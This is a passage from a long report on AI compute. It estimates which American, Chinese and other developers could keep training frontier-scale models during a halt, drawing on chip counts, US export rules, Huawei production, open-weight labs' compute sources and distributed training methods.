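| OpenAI or Anthropic | Google, Meta, SpaceXAI, Microsoft | Anthropic or OpenAI | Amazon, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines | 5 |
| Google DeepMind | Meta, SpaceXAI, Microsoft | OpenAI, Anthropic | the same three | 5 |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Meta, SpaceXAI, Microsoft | none | the same three | 3 |
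| Those three plus Meta and SpaceXAI | Microsoft | none | the same three | 1 |

The grades for Microsoft and Amazon are the least certain. If Microsoft needs another year, the counts fall to four, two and none. If Ergo took much more compute than its size suggests, Amazon is able now and the counts rise to six, four and two.

The compute needed to train a frontier model would also keep rising. A year after one lab halted, it would be 4 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and Microsoft would need roughly 60,000 to 75,000 GB200s for a 90-day run, about four times as many as it used this summer. Microsoft buys around a fifth of Nvidia's data center output, so it could get that many if it was willing to turn customers away. Amazon and the two young labs would fall further behind the requirement.

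In the third case, Microsoft would be the only company left in the United States to raise the bar. Amazon would probably reach the bar within the year, which would bring the number of companies back to two.

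## Which Chinese companies could train at frontier scale

If every American company stopped frontier training, most of the large developers left would be Chinese. China has enough AI chips for several of them, but the chips are split among dozens of owners, and more than a third are in other countries. Alibaba could probably continue with the chips it has in China. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, depends more on chips it rents in Southeast Asia, and a US rule from November 2026 may soon cut off its access to them.

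### How much compute China has

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis in a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, adds up the chips that Chinese companies had bought, smuggled, made or rented by about the end of 2025:

| Source of chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled into China | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
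| Made by Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented in data centers abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The figure for legal purchases is the most reliable, because the sellers are public companies that report their sales. Nearly half of it consists of about 1.5 million H20s, a chip that Nvidia slowed down to comply with export rules. An H20 runs at about 15% of an H100's speed but moves data to and from its memory quickly, so it suits inference much better than training.

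ChinaTalk raised its median estimate of chip smuggling into China in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after a case came to light in which Supermicro executives had allegedly plotted to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China. Epoch AI's two-year range of 300,000 to 1.6 million is higher but overlaps with ChinaTalk's estimate.

The rented chips are the largest and least certain part. ChinaTalk asked the four big American cloud companies how much of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would answer. It also doubted that Chinese developers could use these chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data back and forth. A reader who objected in the comments seems to be right, because the chips in a run have to be close to each other but the engineers directing them can be far away. Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model partly on Nvidia chips outside China.

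There are two rough checks on the total. A companion ChinaTalk article estimated it from the computing that China's AI industry needs and also got about 2.8 million, although its author admits to a good deal of guesswork. Separately, a Chinese official said in a speech that the country had 1.59 million petaflops of AI compute at the end of 2025. If that figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counts inside China.

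### Nine to one

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), published in October by the research group Forethought, puts the American advantage over China in compute at about 9 to 1. ChinaTalk's figures imply a smaller advantage. If China could use 2.8 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, everyone else combined had about six times as much. The older *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which catalogued more than 500 AI supercomputers from public data, gave a still lower ratio of 5 to 1, with about 75% of the total performance in the United States and 15% in China.

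Much of the difference probably comes from dates, because American companies added chips much faster than Chinese ones in 2025 and 2026. If China's stock at home grew from 1.8 million to 2.7 million H100-equivalents during 2026, which is roughly what Huawei's production would add, and its rented stock stayed at 1 million, China would have 3.7 million of the about 39 million running worldwide at the end of the year. Everyone else would have between nine and ten times as much. The ratio also depends on whether rented chips count toward China's total. Leaving them out raises the ratio for the end of 2025 from 6 to 10.

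Once the Americans have stopped, it is more useful to compare China's compute with that of a single developer than with the American total. SpaceXAI, for example, used about 620,000 H100-equivalents in December 2025. If China pooled all its compute in one project, it would have about 4.5 times that amount, or 3 times if it lost the rented chips. But Epoch AI estimates that Google alone has nearly twice the Chinese total.

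China's chips are now divided among companies, and probably none of them has a fleet as large as SpaceXAI's. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. Dividing the December 2025 fleets of OpenAI and Anthropic by 3.5 gives 500,000 and 340,000, or 80% and 55% of SpaceXAI's fleet. American fleets grew a lot between December and Parrack's estimate, so the leading Chinese company may have more than this now.

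Parrack also argues that 3.5 times the compute makes research only about 1.9 times as fast, because researchers can't keep splitting their work into more parallel parts. A Chinese company would therefore fall behind an American lab more slowly than its chip count suggests. Parrack also considers the possibility that China could pool its compute while the United States could not, which would narrow the gap.

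### What American export rules allow

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, has changed the rules three times in 2026. In January, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chip exports to China from presumed denial to case-by-case review. Under the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), the buyer must screen its customers to keep banned parties from using the chips remotely, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. The exporter must also name remote users in China and seven other places.

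Chinese companies can still apply to buy some advanced American chips, but in practice this route is closed for now. Nvidia announced on 17 November that it was halting all sales to China, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a newsletter post that draws on the New York Times and The Information. The Chinese government has also been blocking imports of Nvidia chips and pressing companies to buy Chinese ones.

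In the second change, at the end of May, the Commerce Department confirmed an existing licensing requirement for Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, though this was reported as an extension. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains that the requirement dates from November 2023 and applies wherever the subsidiary is, if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. The guidance also let genuine data center operators keep using the chips they had until further notice.

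Chinese companies could still rent chips that belonged to somebody else. BIS (2026) closed much of this gap in mid-November with a rule on remote access, meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the controls. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), since 19 November anyone sending advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world needs a licence if they know that it will provide "significant" compute to companies with Chinese parents.

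The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the size in bits of the numbers it processes. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800, and the threshold is about 760 H100s. A 90-day training run at the bar takes almost 50 times as many H100s. Splitting the work between several sites doesn't avoid the limit, which also applies to linked data centers as a group.

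Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". An operator that needs no more American chips might accept the restrictions and keep its Chinese tenants, though few would want to give up new chips. BIS is accepting comments until January and could change the rule.

Before the rule came out, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report that relays the South China Morning Post, forecast that the compute China accesses remotely would grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That forecast now looks too high. Parekh reports that Moonshot has already dropped a planned $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia.

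If the American government made all its own companies stop training, it would be even less likely to grant licences that let Chinese companies train on American chips. It is therefore safer to judge a Chinese company by what it has in China.

### What China can make for itself

Huawei is China's largest designer of AI chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, Epoch AI, September 2026) projects that Huawei will produce about a 25th as much compute as Nvidia this year. Epoch AI's full report puts Huawei's output at 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100-equivalents, up from 800,000 chips in 2025.

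The main limit is the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that AI chips need, which consists of memory chips stacked beside the processor. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026. Chinese manufacturers are only beginning to produce HBM in quantity. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese HBM will go into about 240,000 of this year's 1.5 million Huawei chips.

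Half of the 1.5 million use slower ordinary memory instead. These are a version of the Ascend 950 that Huawei designed for the first stage of inference, when a model reads its prompt. At half an H100 each, they account for about 375,000 of the 880,000 H100-equivalents, which leaves roughly 500,000 that are better suited to training.

Chipmaking equipment is the other limit. American controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, out of China. The foundry SMIC, which makes most of Huawei's new processors, can therefore fit only about half as many transistors in a given area as TSMC, and Epoch AI expects that gap to last until 2030. In July 2025, *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cited reports that fewer than half of SMIC's advanced chips worked, compared with about 90% at TSMC.

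Huawei can't meet demand for its AI chips at home, and in September it shelved plans to sell them abroad (Shilov 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. It estimates how much heat the cooling equipment on each roof could remove, and from that how much power the chips inside could draw. Three buildings were running, with about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. Together these are equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in the world, has about 14 times as much capacity.

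Horinger is still big enough to train a model at the bar. If its buildings could work as one cluster at 30% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take

10^26 ÷ (81,000 × 0.3 × 10^15) ≈ 4.1 million seconds, or 48 days.

At 15%, which may be more realistic for Huawei's chips, it would take 95 days. According to Epoch AI, the world's largest AI data center in August 2024 was Google's site in Papillion, with about 80,000 H100-equivalents, so Huawei's flagship is about two years behind the record. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the campus will reach 104,000 H100-equivalents in late December, when a fourth building opens, and 141,000 in early 2028.

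Training on so many Huawei chips is difficult, partly because Huawei's software, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek gave up an attempt to train a model on Ascend chips even though Huawei had sent engineers to help. By mid-2025, Huawei's own published training runs had used only several thousand chips. The food delivery company Meituan has since claimed to have trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese chips, though Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* treats the claim's technical plausibility as an open question. If Meituan's chips are about as fast as the 910C, its cluster is equivalent to around 38,000 H100s, almost exactly what a 90-day run at the bar takes. If they are closer to the 910B, it is equivalent to less than half that.

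### Whether the controls hold China back

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) describes chips as the main thing Chinese developers lack, since they have talent, data and cheap energy. It quotes an executive at a large Chinese technology company who called the effect of supplying controlled American chips to China "huge, really huge". Anthropic competes with these developers and would gain from tighter rules, but Chinese complaints about chips are easy to find elsewhere. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 is about as fast as an H100, so those exports would also double the compute ChinaTalk thinks China has.

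The opposing view is that scarcity has given Chinese companies a reason to buy, fix and improve Chinese chips, which they had little reason to do before the controls began to limit supply. Blablová and Rahman found that developers had trained more than 90% of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 on Western hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei’s Ascend and Kunpeng progress* describes how Beijing now pushes its companies towards local chips, and Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run some popular models and are beginning to train others. Epoch AI doubts that Huawei will catch up, but accepts that developers who run large jobs on Ascend chips find faults in CANN, which Huawei can then repair.

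Anthropic replies that China was spending heavily on its chip industry years before the controls. Its industrial plan Made in China 2025, for instance, dates from 2015. SemiAnalysis also thinks Beijing wants a domestic supply of compute for its own long-term reasons. These points weaken the claim that the controls caused China's chip effort, but not the claim that they brought Huawei its customers. Sales to companies that would otherwise have bought Nvidia's chips are worth a lot to Huawei, and subsidies can't easily replace them.

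The controls reduce China's compute immediately, but the stronger chip industry they encourage won't show until about 2030. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates 12 to 18 million in 2030. Epoch describes this as small beside Nvidia's output, but it is close to all the AI compute in the world at the end of 2025, which would matter more if American companies had stopped training. The controls clearly reduce the number of Chinese companies that could keep training through a halt of a year or two, but they may increase the number that could do so if the halt lasted into the 2030s.

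### The four platform companies

Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu are the Chinese counterparts of the American hyperscalers. They earn money from shopping, advertising, games and cloud services, and use some of it to build AI models. At least Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent could afford the yearly cost of training at frontier scale.

**Alibaba** promised in February 2025 to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI over three years. It designs its own chips through a subsidiary, T-Head, which had sold about 470,000 of them by ChinaTalk's count. The chips are weak, and together they equal 70,500 H100s. Epoch AI's June table of data centers listed Alibaba's Zhangbei site at about 130,000 H100-equivalents, enough on its own for a training run that meets the bar. That figure is uncertain, because in November Cottier and Bye named only two sites in China that probably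 match or exceed Horinger, and Zhangbei wasn't one of them.

Alibaba says its latest flagship, Qwen4-Max, rivals Anthropic's and OpenAI's models (Bloomberg, *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*, November 2026). Alibaba is known for open-weight models, but it kept this one closed, and its size is unknown. A year earlier, Alibaba said Qwen3-Max had over a trillion weights in total and was trained on 36 trillion tokens of text. If Qwen3-Max uses between 35 billion and 100 billion weights per token, its pre-training took 0.8 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If training compute has since grown four- to fivefold, Qwen4-Max would have taken between 3 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, about Microsoft's level.

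**ByteDance** is the biggest spender of the four. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that the company planned about 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) of capital spending for 2026, roughly half of it on AI processors. Of the four, only ByteDance is among the 12 developers that had passed 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, according to Epoch AI's list. The research firm Omdia estimated that ByteDance ordered about 230,000 Nvidia chips in 2024. Many were H20s, and if all were, the order would amount to only 35,000 H100-equivalents. ByteDance's weakness is that it has looked abroad for training compute. The cluster that Oracle runs for it in Johor, Malaysia, is the largest uncertainty in ChinaTalk's estimate of rented compute.

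An American halt would threaten that cluster because Oracle is an American company and the chips fall under the new rule. ByteDance must also have a large number of chips in China to run Doubao, the country's most popular chatbot. In 2025, it planned to use Huawei chips for inference and keep its Nvidia chips for training. To train entirely in China, it would have to divert chips from Doubao and move some of its training to Huawei hardware.

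**Tencent** spent about 77 billion yuan, or $11 billion, on capital projects in 2024. Omdia estimated that it ordered as many Nvidia chips that year as ByteDance. Like ByteDance, it rents compute in Southeast Asia and planned to use Huawei chips for inference. Its models have been smaller. HY 2.0, from December 2025, uses 32 billion of its weights for each token. Tencent would have to train a considerably larger model to reach 10^26 FLOP, because one of that design would need over 500 trillion tokens of training text, many times what developers normally use. Also in December 2025, Tencent made Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, its chief AI scientist.

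**Baidu** is the smallest of the four and the least dependent on Nvidia. Its chip subsidiary, Kunlunxin, had sold about 200,000 chips, which ChinaTalk converts to 25,800 H100-equivalents. Even if Baidu had kept all of them, it would have too few for a 90-day training run at frontier scale. It would have to buy Huawei chips, which other buyers are already waiting for.

### The count when all American companies stop

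Huawei also belongs in the count. It owns Horinger and a site of similar size in Wuhu, makes its own chips, and was on the mid-2025 list of developers that had trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. It has not yet shown that it can train a model on tens of thousands of its chips at once.

| Company | Grade | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Able alone, narrowly | No known run at the bar |
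| ByteDance | Able on others' terms | Training chips abroad, under US rules |
| Huawei | Able later, 6 to 12 months | Little experience with very large runs |
| Tencent | Able later, 6 to 12 months | Smaller models, some compute abroad |
| Baidu | Able later, 1 to 2 years | Too few chips |

Two Chinese platform companies could therefore continue training at the frontier now, one of them without American permission, and three more could do so within two years. Developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax, which publish their weights and own few chips, would add to the total if they could get the compute. Meituan would be a sixth company in the table if its claim is right.

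The grades for Alibaba and ByteDance could easily be wrong. If Zhangbei is much smaller than Epoch AI's June estimate, Alibaba may need several months to gather enough chips, and no Chinese platform company could train at frontier scale on its own today. If ByteDance has more training chips in China than its orders suggest, both Alibaba and ByteDance could. Otherwise, ByteDance could probably get there within a year by moving its training to China, though its products would suffer somewhat.

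The bar would probably stay where it is for a while in this case, because a run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy roughly the whole chip fleet of a leading Chinese company for 90 days. In the first three halt cases, other American companies would keep raising the bar. Alibaba and ByteDance would at first add two companies to the count in each of those cases, but without American chips neither is likely to keep up for a year.

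## Whether open-weight developers depend on compute they cannot obtain themselves

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model so far, with 2.8 trillion weights. About 20,000 of the Nvidia chips behind Moonshot's models come from Alibaba, one of its largest investors. Most open-weight developers similarly have a capable team but rely on chips that another company owns and could want back.

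### Five sources of chips, and who can cut them off

| Source of compute | Who can cut it off | Developers that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips the developer owns | Nobody quickly, though governments can block new purchases | Mistral, Nvidia |
| Chips rented at home | The cloud provider or the home government | Z.ai, MiniMax, Reflection AI |
| Chips rented abroad | The provider, its government and, for American chips, Washington | Moonshot |
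| Chips of a parent or investor | The parent or investor | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax |
| Scattered machines pooled over the internet | No single party | Volunteer projects |

Chips in a developer's own building keep working for years, so a halt of a year or two by other companies would hardly affect them. Access to rented chips depends on the contract. Access to an investor's chips is harder to predict, because the investor profits if the developer does well but may also compete with it. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reports that some people inside Alibaba are disappointed that K3 beats Alibaba's own Qwen models.

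### The Chinese developers

DeepSeek depends least on outsiders for compute. It grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, which bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips before American export controls began. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that the fund had around 50,000 newer Nvidia chips, including about 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s. If the rest were H20s, which are much slower, the 50,000 would equal about 25,000 H100s. That is a quarter of what an actor needs to keep training at the bar, and the estimate is almost two years old.

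DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives enough detail to estimate the size of its latest large run. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, of which it uses 49 billion for each token, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 33 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per active weight per token, the run comes to

6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 10^25 FLOP,

a tenth of the bar. The smaller V4-Flash took about a quarter as much.

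It is less clear which chips DeepSeek used. Huawei said its chips did part of the training of Flash, and DeepSeek did not say whether it also used Nvidia's, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, which cites Reuters. Tom's Hardware wrote that V4 avoided Nvidia's supply chain entirely by training on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei's statement doesn't support that, and Quartz (2026) reported that nobody outside knows how the training was split between the two companies' chips. DeepSeek did say that a shortage of high-end compute limited how much of V4-Pro it could offer, which was why Pro cost up to 12 times as much as Flash.

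Moonshot has a stronger model than DeepSeek and a much messier chip supply. It trained its previous flagship, Kimi K2, on a cluster of Nvidia H800s (InfoQ, 2025). *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 32 billion active weights and 15.5 trillion training tokens, which implies about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. K3 has 104 billion active weights, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*. If Moonshot trained it on between 15.5 trillion tokens, as with K2, and 33 trillion, as with V4-Pro, pre-training took 1 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Reaching the bar by pre-training alone would have taken 160 trillion tokens.

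The Alibaba cluster could handle a bigger run than that. If its chips are H200s, as Bloomberg's sources said, 20,000 of them would finish a run at the bar in about five and a half months. Alibaba denies supplying H200s but doesn't deny the arrangement. Reuters describes the cluster as "a key portion" of the computing power behind the Kimi models, so Moonshot has other chips. The US government says Moonshot bought some of Nvidia's newer Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*. A person familiar with the company confirmed to Bloomberg that it gets Blackwell chips through Southeast Asia, but didn't confirm whether it rents or buys them.

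Even so, Moonshot is short of compute. DIGITIMES's *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers after K3 came out because demand strained its capacity. Moonshot released an update, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October. Such updates usually start from an existing base model, so K3.1 probably needed far less new compute than K3, although no figure is public. Compute is a bigger constraint on the next full model, Kimi K4. The Information's *Chinese AI Startup Moonshot Seeks More Nvidia Blackwell Chips for Next Model* (2026) reports that Moonshot wants K4 to be significantly larger than K3 and would need more Nvidia chips to train it.

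In early November, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, citing CNBC, reported that Moonshot was in talks to lease 8,000 or more Nvidia chips in Europe, mainly for inference, and was also interested in training capacity. *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) described this as a loophole in American law. Two weeks later, the US remote-access rule closed much of that loophole. If the chips were Blackwells, 8,000 of them would be about 26 times the rule's licence threshold.

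Renting servers inside China costs even more. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report on financing documents for 32 servers in the western city of Qingyang. They cost about $2 million each to rent, roughly 350% above the American rate. The owner, a self-described drone distributor, had bought them from a seller of alcoholic drinks. Moonshot disputes the documents and denies any business relationship with the owner. If the price is typical, the 5,000 such servers that would give Moonshot 100,000 H100-equivalents would cost $10 billion for the same rental term. The grey market can therefore fill gaps in a developer's compute, but hardly any developer could afford to build a frontier fleet from it.

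Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, owns and leases some equipment but relies mainly on outside providers for training compute (Denain and Wu). It spent 2.1 billion yuan, about $310 million, on R&D in the first six months of 2026 (Mo and Baptista, *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows*). If Z.ai had spent all of that on renting compute, it could have kept 24,000 to 48,000 H100s running for those six months at $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. GLM-5, its February 2026 flagship model, has 40 billion active weights and was pre-trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, which took about 7 × 10^24 FLOP.

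The company has also told investors that demand for compute has exceeded supply since February. CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026) reports that Z.ai has tuned its models for Chinese chips and claims they run about as efficiently on those chips as on the best foreign ones. The claim covers only inference. Moving inference to Chinese chips could free some Nvidia chips for training, but it doesn't show that Z.ai can train a large model without Nvidia chips.

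MiniMax, based in Shanghai, rents all its R&D compute. Its *Revision of Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026), a stock exchange filing, sets out its dealings with Alibaba, which owns about 11% of MiniMax's shares. MiniMax paid Alibaba Cloud $75.9 million in 2025, equal to 30% of its R&D spending, and almost as much in the first half of 2026. In August the two companies raised the ceiling on these payments for 2026 from $115 million to $300 million, with ceilings of $400 million for 2027 and $500 million for 2028.

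MiniMax has more money than its size suggests. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports $297 million of R&D spending, up 139% in a year, mainly because of cloud fees for training. The company had only 568 employees and no significant capital commitments, so it doesn't seem to be building data centers. In July it raised new money, of which it plans to spend about $1.6 billion on computing and model research by the end of 2027. That adds $93 million a month to the earlier rate, for a total of

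2 × $297 million + 12 × $93 million ≈ $1.7 billion a year.

Renting 100,000 H100s costs $1.3 billion to $2.6 billion. MiniMax could therefore almost afford to train at the bar until the end of 2027, although it spent only $253 million on R&D in 2025. But it would still have to find the chips. Its 2027 spending ceiling with Alibaba would cover only 15,000 to 30,000 H100s, even if none of them served customers, and MiniMax would need to get the rest from other clouds while rival Chinese developers are also looking.

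Alibaba supplies compute to Moonshot and MiniMax, owns shares in both, and has barely enough chips for its own training run at the bar. If it kept all its chips for Qwen, both companies would lose a large part of their compute. If it gave Moonshot enough for a run at the bar, it might have too few left for its own. So Moonshot and MiniMax can't each count as an extra actor on top of Alibaba.

### Developers outside China

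Nvidia, which publishes the open-weight Nemotron models, is the one company here that could hardly run short of chips. It already rents back many of its own chips from cloud companies, and in late 2025 it reported $26 billion of commitments for cloud services over several years. Its models have needed far less compute than that would buy. Nemotron-4, from 2024, had 340 billion weights, all of them active, and took about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Nvidia said in late 2025 that Nemotron 3 Ultra would use up to 50 billion active weights, so training it on 30 trillion tokens would have taken only half as much compute. SemiAnalysis found this year that Ultra was still behind an older Kimi model, K2.6, at coding. To train a frontier model, Nvidia would need a bigger project and some practice with very large runs.

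Mistral is the largest independent developer in Europe. It said it trained its December 2025 model, Mistral Large 3, on 3,000 H200s. That many chips perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP in three months. In March 2026 Mistral borrowed $830 million to put 13,800 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in a data center near Paris. Those equal about 34,500 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic and would need just over three months for a run at the bar, if Mistral used none of them to serve customers. The fleet is about a third of what sustained training takes. Mistral can keep using it whatever American companies decide, but it needs Nvidia's chips and the US government's permission to expand.

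Reflection AI, an American startup, rents chips from SpaceX for $150 million a month. At the price Anthropic paid in June, that would cover about 39,000 chips. If they're all Blackwells, they equal nearly 100,000 H100s and would just meet the bar for R&D. The true number is likely lower, because newer chips probably cost more each. Reflection has no known training run near this size. SpaceX is one of the companies that stop in the third halt case. It could end its own training and still rent to Reflection, but a government order to stop might well cover both.

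Ai2, a nonprofit institute in Seattle, publishes its training data and code as well as its weights, which makes it valuable to researchers. It trained the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 on about 1,000 H100s in under two months, using around 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the bar. In 2025 Nvidia and the US National Science Foundation pledged it $152 million over five years, which would cover less than a month of spending at the bar. Its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left for Microsoft's Superintelligence team in 2026.

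### Whether efficiency makes up for scarce chips

DeepSeek and Moonshot do very well with a fraction of the leaders' compute, so counting chips may underrate them. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether better methods can make up for a tenfold difference. A method that both sides adopt doesn't narrow the gap unless it helps the company with less compute more.

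A compute-poor lab could try to invent better methods than the leaders. Scarcity encourages this, since a lab with small training runs loses less if an unusual design fails. But testing ideas also takes compute, and some inventions help more at larger scale. The leaders also pay researchers more. Epoch AI estimates that early-career research salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic are about twice DeepSeek's after adjusting for purchasing power. Many of the most important methods came from compute-rich labs, including reasoning models, which compute for longer before answering.

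Copying an AI advance costs less than making it first. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release, and several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But the copier has to work out which details matter and then run its own training, perhaps for three months, while the leader keeps advancing. Leaders can copy too, and developers that publish their methods are especially easy to copy. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend far more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying hasn't eliminated most of their research costs.

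Training on a stronger model's outputs, known as distillation, seems to help most, and Epoch AI guesses that it saves several times the compute. For example, Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, though distillation was only part of how Ai2 trained it. Epoch concludes that compute-poor labs probably can't make up the whole factor of ten, but says the evidence is thin.

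The models released since then mostly support this. The four-month lag that Epoch AI found for the best open-weight models this year comes from an index that combines many tests. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimated Kimi K3's score on the same index shortly after the model's release and got a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. The lag was only 1.2 to 1.6 months on an index by the firm Artificial Analysis, which gives more than half its weight to coding and agent tasks, where K3 is strong. On the mathematics test FrontierMath, K3 was behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model. DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model lagged by three to six months.

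It's possible to turn a lag into compute and check Epoch AI's guess. The largest runs grow four- to fivefold a year, and Epoch AI has estimated in the past that better algorithms make the same compute go about three times as far each year. Together, that makes roughly thirteenfold a year, so five months of lag is worth a factor of

13^(5/12) ≈ 3.

K3's pre-training was probably 8 to 32 times smaller than that of GPT-5.6, its rival from OpenAI at the time, if Microsoft's comparison with its own model gives the right size for GPT-5.6. Moonshot therefore seems to have made up a factor of three to eleven by other means. Part of this came from K3's design. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) claims that K3 scales about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2. These inputs are all rough, but a several-fold gain is about what Epoch AI expected, and it isn't enough to catch up.

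An open model has caught up once before. SemiAnalysis dates this to December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o on SemiAnalysis's composite score, 94.1 to 95.5. OpenAI had spent much of that period making GPT-4-level models cheaper and faster instead of smarter, and the gap opened again with reasoning models. Scarce chips matter much less when the leaders aren't pushing ahead, as would be the case in a halt.

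Moonshot might therefore match an ordinary 10^26 FLOP model with a third of the compute or less. The grades below don't reflect this, because Microsoft or Alibaba could adopt many of the same methods from published reports. Someone who cares more about model quality than the size of the training run could reasonably grade Moonshot higher.

### Pooling scattered machines

Developers without a data center could in principle pool chips owned by many people, but sending data between the chips would slow training. In ordinary training, the chips combine their corrections to the weights after every step. For a model with 72 billion weights in 16-bit numbers, one full set of corrections is 144 gigabytes. Sending it over a connection of one gigabit per second takes 19 minutes, while the computing for a step usually takes seconds.

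DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, makes the exchange rarer:

1. Every participant starts with a full copy of the model.
2. Each trains its copy alone for dozens or hundreds of steps, on different data.
3. The participants send each other the total change in their weights, which they can first compress.
4. They average the changes, update their copies and start again.

If participants exchange changes every 30 steps and compress them a hundredfold, the 19 minutes become about 12 seconds per 30 steps. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, which can make the model learn a little less from each token.

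The largest known training run to pool participants' chips over the ordinary internet is Covenant-72B, which the Templar project finished in March 2026. Templar pays participants in cryptocurrency, and about 20 took part at a time, each with eight Nvidia chips. The model was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, which took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1/200 of the bar for frontier training.

Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that such runs had grown about twentyfold a year. At that pace, one would reach the bar of 10^26 FLOP in a little under two years, or in three and a half if the bar keeps rising as it has. Growth will probably slow well before then. A 90-day run at the bar needs about 15,000 Blackwell chips, whose owners could rent them to paying customers instead. Each participant also has to hold the whole model. Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes even in a compressed 4-bit format, and training it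 would take several times that much memory, more than a server with eight of the newest Nvidia chips has.

The same methods are more useful to a company with several medium-sized data centers. Three sites with 13,000 H100s each would together have enough compute for a training run that meets the bar, and a few fast private links are much easier to arrange than thousands of volunteers. But pooling chips the company already has doesn't end its dependence on whoever supplies them.

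### What a published model gives to others

Anyone can download K3's weights, but using them takes money and skill. Holding the 1.4 terabytes of weights in memory takes about 18 H100s. According to Fortune (2026), companies that use open models often need more technical expertise and have to rent chips from a cloud provider.

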